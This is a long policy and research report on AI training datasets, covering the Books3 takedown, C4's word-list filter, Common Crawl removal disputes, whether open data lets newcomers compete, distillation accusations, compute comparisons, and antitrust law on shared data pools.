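The Pile, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combined 22 collections of text. One of them, Books3, contained about 197,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser had obtained from a pirate library. Presser wanted independent developers to have a collection comparable to the books OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Meta used Books3 for its first Llama model, and Bloomberg used the Pile for a finance model.

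In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down at the request of the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and authors. Copies kept circulating on file-sharing networks. Other datasets already included Books3, among them the first version of RedPajama, whose publisher later disabled the books section. Volunteers published a version of the Pile without the disputed material, but developers who had saved the original could still use it.

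A dataset can remain in use after it is taken down. Apple released its OpenELM models in April 2024, eight months after the takedown, and its paper lists both the Pile and RedPajama's books among their training data. Apple may have downloaded both before the takedown. In September 2025, two authors sued the company, alleging that it had trained on pirated copies of their books.

The episode probably also made developers less willing to disclose their data. Meta had named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model, and book authors cited that paper when they sued the company in July 2023. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it did not list its data sources. Lawsuits can't be the only reason, because OpenAI had already withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

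Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, argued in 2025 that copyright lawsuits had made companies much less transparent without meaningfully changing where they got their data. Biderman added that researchers at some companies had blamed lawsuits for preventing them from publishing work on data. Biderman advocates open data, but companies have a clear incentive to stay silent, since naming a disputed dataset gives authors evidence and makes the developer easier to sue. When companies don't disclose their datasets, faults are also harder to correct, because outsiders don't know which companies to warn.

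In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a replacement made from public-domain and openly licensed text. Future developers can use it to avoid the problem, but it doesn't change what existing models learned from Books3.

### C4's word list

C4 is missing text because Google, when it built the corpus, removed every page containing any word from a list of obscenities. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Google trained its T5 and Switch Transformer models on C4. The corpus also supplied part of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, so the filter affected Llama even though Meta had no part in choosing it.

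Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word list to find out what the list had removed. The list had cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages were about three times as long on average as the rest, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

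The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Of the pages containing "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those containing "lesbian". Several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

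The filter also removed some varieties of English much more often than others:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the word list | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

These estimates are rough because the program that identified the varieties was trained on tweets, which differ from most web pages. It also classified the language of a page, not the identity of its author.

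The word list explains only part of the imbalance in the last column. Even if it had not removed 42% of the pages in African American English, those pages would have made up only about 0.1% of the corpus. Most of the shortage has other causes, such as which pages people publish, which ones Common Crawl visits and how the program labels them. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such text to work worse for the groups it leaves out, but they did not test this by training models with and without the filter.

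"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" advised developers not to use word lists to filter web text, and a version of C4 made without one was released with the paper, so developers have had a repaired version since 2021. But C4 with the word list remained the standard version, and Baack found that the publishers of popular Common Crawl corpora had not updated their filters in response to criticism. Baack's counts of C4 users don't show how many chose the repaired version.

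Developers corrected these faults mainly in newer corpora, which use different filters. FineWeb and the training data for Llama 3 exclude web addresses on blocklists, while the open corpus Dolma uses trained classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). These methods have side effects too. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared several filters on pages from a 2024 crawl, using sentences that named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier like Dolma's removed far fewer, 0.9% and 0.3%, but the gap was proportionally larger.

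Part of that gap is intentional, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The experiment probably understates how much text C4's rule removes, because it removed single sentences, whereas C4 removed whole pages.

Changing the filter also changes which text is removed. A second classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma-style classifier flagged. Outsiders may struggle to track these changes because most of the recent developers whose reports Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed do not publish their filtering code.

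### Removing news from Common Crawl

Publishers object to Common Crawl because it copies and distributes their articles without permission. The New York Times asked it to remove Times articles in July 2023, and a spokesperson said in November that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the group that about half of its members' content was gone.

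In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that many of these articles were still in the archive. He examined the files directly and found no sign that anyone had modified their contents since 2016, according to PPC Land. The search tool on Common Crawl's website showed no captures of nytimes.com for any crawl from 2013 to 2022, even though most of those crawls contained Times articles. The tool gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from its results that its articles were gone.

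Common Crawl's director replied the same day, denying that he had lied to publishers (Skrenta, 2025, *Setting the Record Straight*). He said Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. On this account, an empty search result reflects how the index works and is not meant to deceive.

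This reply disputes Reisner's accusation but confirms the main finding, that the articles remain in the old files. It does not explain how half of the Danish content could have been "removed". Whatever the intention, the search tool is not a reliable way to check whether the archive still holds these publishers' work.

The main obstacle to deletion may be cost. Common Crawl could in principle write new files without the articles, but it would have to process a huge archive and update the index that records where each page is stored. Digital Content Next, the US publishers' association, claims that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was following removal instructions, then later said that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so.

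Common Crawl's public list of legal opt-out requests dates from September 2025. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many people who used its data did not know about these requests. The list includes the BBC, the Guardian and Reuters. One entry, from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, covers more than 900 news websites.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance sent Common Crawl a letter with further requests on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). It asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request and prohibit the use of its archive for AI, according to the Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

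Digital Content Next sent its cease-and-desist letter in June, demanding removal and arguing that copyright law requires permission in advance, so publishers should not have to opt out. The association's lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removal amount to misrepresentation (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). These are one side's legal claims, and Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

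Opting out of future crawls does not remove existing copies. If the owner of the gardening site blocks CCBot today, the next crawl will not include the page on pruning apple trees, but anyone can still download the 2019 crawl that contains it. C4 may contain a cleaned copy from that crawl, and FineWeb may contain one from a later crawl. Developers have saved their own copies of both corpora, and some have already trained models on them. The gardening portal that republished the page has not opted out, so CCBot may collect the same text from there.

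The opt-out list could exclude more text than blocking the crawler does if developers also applied it to corpora they already have, but it is only a statement of the publisher's wishes. If most developers followed it, the same newspapers would be missing from all their models' training data.

### How far a repair travels

LAION and its partners had to match the hashes only once for every developer who uses Re-LAION-5B to benefit. But each intermediate copy of a dataset adds a chance that a correction won't reach developers downstream.

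Suppose developers are about to train 100 models on text from a faulty corpus, 60 on the corpus itself and 40 on corpora derived from it. The publisher releases a corrected version, and the developers of 30 of the 60 models switch to it. The publishers of the derived corpora used for ten of the other models also make corrections, and the developers of five of those models switch. The correction reaches only 35 of the 100 models, even though the original publisher did everything right. The numbers are invented, but the losses at each step have parallels in the Books3 and C4 cases.

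Developers sometimes have good reasons not to update. A researcher who wants to compare a new model with an older one needs the same data for both, and a company may not want to repeat expensive tests on a new version. Publishers could help by numbering their versions and announcing exactly what changed. Developers would also need to record which version they used for each model, or they would not know which models a fault affects.

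In these four cases, legal pressure seems to have affected how quickly dataset publishers responded. LAION withdrew its dataset immediately when the material was clearly illegal, and the host of Books3 took it down after a rights group complained. C4's word list broke no obvious law, and the standard version still uses it. Common Crawl faces legal threats but disputes the publishers' claims, and its old files remain available.

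Correcting a dataset does not fix models already trained on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, but nobody can do this for a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people already have copies on their own computers.

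## Market evidence: whether common data lets new developers compete

Copies of published data are hard to recall. This makes a corpus harder to repair, but it also means new developers can still download much of the text that earlier developers trained on. Free text therefore lowers one entry barrier, which is a cost or obstacle that new competitors face and established firms do not. How much that matters depends on what else a competitive model needs.

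### What newcomers have built from open data

The strictest test uses only text that anyone may legally reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources. Code makes up 63% of it, government and legal documents 16%, and wikis 7%. Web pages make up only 3%, because few carry an open license, and a Creative Commons mark on a page may cover only a single photograph. The team searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for such marks, then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand.

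Most "open" corpora don't meet this standard. FineWeb's permissive license covers the collection but not the individual pages, whose writers keep their copyright.

To measure how restricting training data to openly licensed text affects performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile outscored those trained on other openly licensed collections on every test, and the one trained on the original Pile on all but two. The FineWeb model scored highest on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on exams of science and general knowledge, but clearly worse on common sense about everyday life. The Common Pile's sources include few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies, so it probably lacks practical advice on tasks such as pruning apple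 trees.

The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The first beat Meta's Llama 1 and other models of the same size and token count on over half of the tests, and was especially good at coding. The second was competitive with Llama 2, even though the team had repeated the data, some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. So about two years after Meta released its small models of 2023, openly licensed text was enough to train models that matched them.

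*Common Corpus* describes a larger and more multilingual collection, assembled by the French company PleIAs. It contains 2 trillion tokens, of which 44% come from books, newspapers and other cultural archives, 20% from governments and only 4% from the web. About half the text is English and 14% is French. Common Corpus did worse than the Common Pile in the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, but the tests were in English, which puts a multilingual collection at a disadvantage.

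Together the two collections hold about 3 trillion tokens, some of them duplicates. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion, according to Held. A new developer who wants that much data has to use web corpora such as FineWeb and accept the legal risk of training on copyrighted pages.

### How far fully open models are from the frontier

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

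These short lags are weak evidence about the effects of common data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe, so their developers may owe much of their success to private data or to the outputs of the models they are trying to match. Some companies publish part of their data. NVIDIA, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*.

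Models whose developers publish all their training data are a better test, and they are further behind. They include the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, a public project with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The most recent evidence comes from Marin's Snowball model, which was trained on 10 trillion tokens and has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion of them for each token. Feuer (2026) estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball is about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

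That lag can't simply be added to Raschka's 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a model of similar size. Feuer also reports a comparison that adjusts for the computing used to train each model. Snowball ranked first, though its lead over the next model was not statistically significant. Feuer calls the method immature, but if the adjustment is sound, Snowball trails mainly because it used less computing, not because its data is worse.

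Marin's next model is much larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Its developers expected pretraining to finish on December 1, 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the project has grown from one full-time employee to ten. A team that small could hardly have collected 18 trillion tokens from scratch. But it also needed chips, and *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife.

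### Data that newcomers cannot download

**Licensed archives.** OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million in cash and credits over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit told investors that its data licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total.

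A license is a fixed cost, so it is hardest to afford for developers with few users. If a license costs $60 million a year, a company with 500 million users pays 12 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $60. However, many developers can use the same text at once, so a publisher could also license its archive to a startup for much less and still profit. Startups face a higher barrier when a contract is exclusive or when a publisher doesn't negotiate with small buyers.

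User conversations show a developer what people ask for and where its model disappoints them. The best-known public collection, WildChat, has about a million conversations with 2.5 million turns. In July 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, so WildChat equals less than two minutes of its traffic. It is unclear how much the extra conversations improve a model, because the companies that have them publish little about it.

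The shortage of expert-written tasks probably affects newcomers most. Feuer writes that other new laboratories have responded by buying closed datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams. Checking the tasks is also expensive. OpenAI's reviewers reduced SWE-bench to 500 verified tasks, but according to Hall, a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares post-training with pretraining in early 2023. Complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources. Lambert thinks funding could solve this, which is plausible because public pretraining corpora also looked inadequate before several well-funded organizations began publishing them.

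### Crawler blocking and who gains from it

The supply of open web text has become less secure since August 2023, when OpenAI explained how site owners could block its crawler. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, found that robots.txt files fully blocked AI crawlers from the sources of about 5% of C4's tokens. The figure was 28% for the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These figures measure site owners' requests, which some crawlers ignore.

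In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also introduced a trial of paid crawling, in which its server can answer a page request with a price, and the crawler either agrees to pay or doesn't get the page. Really Simple Licensing, a scheme that followed in September 2025, lets publishers state their terms in a form that software can read. Over half of all crawler traffic is now for AI, according to Cloudflare figures that Hall cites.

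So far, losing the blocked sites may not hurt general ability much. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without text from sites that had opted out. Excluding that text barely affected general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialized subjects such as biomedicine. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn more from the missing pages.

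Suppose a medical publisher blocks AI crawlers this year and starts selling access. An established developer can keep the copies it made earlier and pay for new articles. A new developer can find some of the old articles in Common Crawl's archive but may not be able to afford the new ones. Blocking protects established developers most where knowledge is specialized or changes quickly. It also gives publishers bargaining power, mainly the large ones, because a small website has little that a developer can't find elsewhere.

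Developers who honor data removals also lose more data than those who don't. Held explains that Marin downloads each dataset from its original publisher and does not republish it, so Marin's next download lacks anything the publisher has removed. For example, Hugging Face updates a large collection of code as programmers opt out. A company with a private copy of an earlier version would still have the removed files unless it chose to delete them.

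Legal risk has a similar effect. *Common Corpus* reports that the developer of GEITje, a Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about its training data. In 2025, Anthropic could afford to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, but a claim for a hundredth of that amount might force a startup to close.

### Search companies and the order against Google

Few site owners will block Google's search crawler, because their pages would disappear from search results. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Google sees 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, and Prince has campaigned against Google on this issue, but the company is also unusually well placed to measure how many pages each crawler visits.

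Google lets site owners opt out of training for its Gemini models without leaving search. In 2025 Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind vice president, testified about a set of training data from which Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because site owners had opted out. He confirmed that Google's search division could still use text from such sites to train AI for search. A new developer without a search engine has nothing comparable to a place in search results to offer sites in return for access to their text.

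The testimony came from the US government's case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 ordered it to share some data with rivals. The European Commission has since imposed a separate requirement under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

| | US court order | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What Google must share | A one-time copy of part of its search index, and some records of how users interact with results, but no advertising data | Anonymized search data |
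| Who can receive it | "Qualified competitors" that meet security standards and have a credible plan to compete in search | Eligible rival search engines and chatbots that search the web |
| Position in early December 2026 | Both sides have appealed | Google has appealed |

The index data in the US order consists of page addresses and facts about each page, such as when Google last crawled it and how likely it is to be spam, but not the text of the pages. A recipient would learn which pages are worth visiting but would still need permission to crawl them. The order should therefore help developers of chatbots that look things up more than developers who need text for pretraining. The spam scores might be useful for filtering a corpus, though every recipient would then rely on Google's judgment.

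The appeals could change all of this. Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court in October to throw out the ruling, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about what the existing order means. Google complains that enforcers are demanding measures the trial judge never intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

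The EU requirement explicitly covers chatbots (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google has appealed, arguing in part that the rules would expose people's search histories without sufficient anonymization (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The privacy concern is real, because people type their names, addresses and illnesses into search engines, though Google also has a commercial reason to raise it. Stronger anonymization would protect users better, but it would probably also remove many of the rare queries that small search engines most need to learn from.

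In both cases an authority ordered Google to share data, and Google is either complying or resisting. This fits the economic models' prediction that a market leader will rarely give valuable data to direct competitors voluntarily.

### When a rival buys into a common vendor

Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, supplied several of the largest AI developers. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

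Other customers reacted within days. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company that year and now intended to leave. Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were reportedly pulling back too. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had been winding that work down for months, so not every departure was a response to Meta. A month later Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff.

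Scale promised to protect customers' information, but an order for training data reveals something about the customer even if nobody sees the finished examples. If Google ordered thousands of difficult chemistry problems, a competitor who learned of the order could guess that Google's next model was weak at chemistry. Customers had accepted this risk while Scale was independent.

An independent vendor helps newcomers by spreading the cost of recruiting experts over many customers. Meta's investment could have deprived them of this benefit, but rival vendors such as Surge AI and Turing reported a sharp rise in demand and took on much of the work. The episode suggests that controlling one vendor does little to keep newcomers out while other vendors can hire the same kinds of experts. It is weaker evidence about price, since a startup may be able to buy the same service as Google but be unable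 to afford enough of it.

### Distillation

A new developer that can't afford expert-written training examples can generate examples with a stronger model instead. This technique, called distillation, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of breaking such terms on a huge scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and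 say it saved the companies considerable time and money.

Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, months after V3 and R1 first came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but they can't explain the original models' success. Similarly, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so anything Moonshot learned from Fable 5 could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

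The amount of data also limits how much distillation can explain. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. They could still matter a lot in post-training, where datasets are small and good worked solutions are expensive to write. Distillation therefore looks more like a substitute for expert-written tasks than for a web corpus. Its scale seems to differ between companies. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

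DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on recent web crawls could give the same explanation. Chinese officials reportedly made a broader defense in July 2026 talks with the United States, calling distillation a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

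Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped. One US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters named none of the three, and all may have reasons to overstate or understate distillation's role. The second view seems more likely, because Chinese developers also have large engineering teams and have published new methods that others have adopted.

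The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If companies do this successfully, and distillation was the main reason the lag was only 93 days, the lag should grow. But it could also grow because of limits on chip exports, or because leading companies change how many of their best models they hold back, so even a clear change would be hard to interpret.

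### Data compared with computing power and better methods

Competition authorities have listed data among the barriers to entry for several years. In its first report, in 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that developers relied mostly on public data, and warned that newcomers would struggle if private data became essential. In a joint statement in July 2024, the EU, UK and US authorities named specialized chips, large-scale computing, data and expertise as critical ingredients that a few firms might control. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission's staff examined the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that these deals could limit other developers' access to computing and engineers. These reports identify ways competition could suffer, but they don't rank data against the other barriers or measure how much each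 one matters.

A rough comparison of computing is possible for models whose size and data are public. A standard approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, longer version | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
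| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B with about twenty times as much computing as Comma used and eighteen times as much text. The model's better scores therefore can't be credited to its data alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rare figure for frontier training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. This upper bound is about forty times the total for Marin's largest run, so the real ratio could be much smaller. He also said that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

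Better algorithms help newcomers if they become public. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, close to the size of Marin's current run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a faster decline for followers, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader of the LessWrong version objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used far more computing than necessary, so matching them with an ordinary model looks like rapid progress.

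By any of these estimates, matching last year's best models quickly gets cheaper, but matching the current best does not. Some improvements help only in very large models, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, so a newcomer with few chips may gain little from reading about them. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because discovering a better method takes many experiments. Even choosing how to mix free data took Marin more than 1,000 small training runs.

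The cost of a single training run can be misleading because it leaves out other costs of developing the model. The final run for DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the US agencies add that it excludes the value of distilled data. A newcomer with $5.6 million and a copy of FineWeb could not have repeated the result in 2024 without the knowledge gained from DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

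Data and algorithms are also hard to separate in these estimates. Epoch AI compares models' capabilities with the computing that went into them and attributes the remaining improvement to software. A cleaner corpus, a set of expert-written tasks or a batch of distilled answers would raise a model's score without adding much computing, so part of the sixfold gain may come from data, only some of which is public.

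The experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models by Kandpal and colleagues is better controlled because only the corpus changed, but it covers only small-scale pretraining. A similar test of private data would compare the same model trained with and without a company's licensed archives, user conversations or expert tasks. Only the companies that own such data could run it, and if they published the result, competitors would learn which data is worth buying.

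## Statutes, cases and agency statements: the antitrust exposure of pooling

Developers who want to share private data with competitors must also consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Members of a shared training data pool can break the law by using the pool to coordinate, for example by learning one another's plans and then competing less. They can also break it by sharing only among themselves and shutting out developers who need the same data. Reducing one risk can increase the other, since admitting every rival prevents exclusion but also shows each member's data to more competitors.

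No court in the United States or the European Union appears to have ruled on a pool of AI training data, so lawyers have to reason from cases about cardboard boxes, newspapers and insurance claims. These cases are a good guide to the questions a court would ask, but less so to its answers.

### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did harm. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, the defendants show that it has a competitive benefit, and the plaintiff can then reply that a less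 restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefit. The American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong enforcement, wants the agencies to recognize a fourth step, in which the court weighs the remaining harm and benefit (*AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*).

**Information exchange.** In *Container Corporation* (1969), 18 companies that supplied about 90% of the cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States told one another, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law even though the companies had not agreed on a price. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the court explained that exchanging information is not illegal in itself. Legality depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. Exchanging current prices in a market with few sellers is the most risky,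 and exchanging old or aggregated figures is much less risky.

**Exclusion.** The closest precedent for a closed data pool may be *Associated Press* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its rules stopped members from selling news to outsiders and let them obstruct applications from their local competitors. The Supreme Court held these rules illegal, even though excluded papers could buy news from other agencies. Later courts have been more cautious. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed.

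**Safety.** The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

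This limit matters for safety filters. If a shared filter makes chatbots more reliable, developers can argue that it improves the product, an ordinary competitive benefit. But a filter that removes information about weapons mainly protects people who are not customers, and it makes the product less useful to some customers. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved fewer hacking tasks after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. A court might have trouble counting the protection of non-customers as a benefit to competition, however valuable it is.

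### Reduced liability and missing guidance

A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government within 90 days of signing an agreement pay only the actual damage if they lose. Notification doesn't make a venture legal. The government also publishes a notice naming the venture's members.

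The act would probably cover a contract to build and test a training corpus together. It does not cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research does not reasonably require, or promises to stay out of other research. A pool could therefore register its joint work on a filter, but not a side agreement that no member will develop a competing filter.

Companies also used to have more official guidance. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies assessed information sharing and described "safety zones", according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The agencies generally would not challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20% of the market. For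 research, they looked for at least three independent competing efforts.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable for modern markets. They advised companies to "review the relevant statutes and caselaw" instead (American Action Forum, *Guidance on Business Collaborations*, 2026). In 2023 they had also withdrawn a safety zone for information exchange in health care, which companies in other industries had used as a model. The safety zone applied when an independent party collected the data, the data was over three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of it.

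On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover, and listed "information and data sharing" as a possible topic. They later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Commenters disagreed about safe harbors, which shield conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors less regulation, asked for safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, while the American Antitrust Institute urged the agencies not to include any.

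The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November. New guidelines would help companies predict what the agencies will do, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

### The European rules on data pools

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

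European law is more specific than American law about data pools. The leading case, *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared information about borrowers' debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a register does not generally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied a record, and every lender can join on the same terms in law and in practice.

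The Commission applied similar reasoning to Insurance Ireland, a trade association that runs a database of insurance claims, which insurers use to detect fraud. The Commission suspected the association of delaying or denying access to some insurers, which would have made it harder for them to enter the Irish market. In 2022 the association made commitments, binding for ten years, to use fair and objective criteria for admission, let insurers use the database without joining the association, and provide a way to appeal a refusal. The Commission accepted these commitments without deciding whether the association had broken the law, so the case is better evidence of what the Commission wants than of what courts require.

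To reduce the risk of coordination, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors advise that members of a data pool should generally see only their own information and the combined figures for everyone else. An independent manager can enforce this. The guidelines also advise that the pool should collect only the data its purpose requires. They treat some exchanges as especially serious, including those about future prices and product features that matter to consumers.

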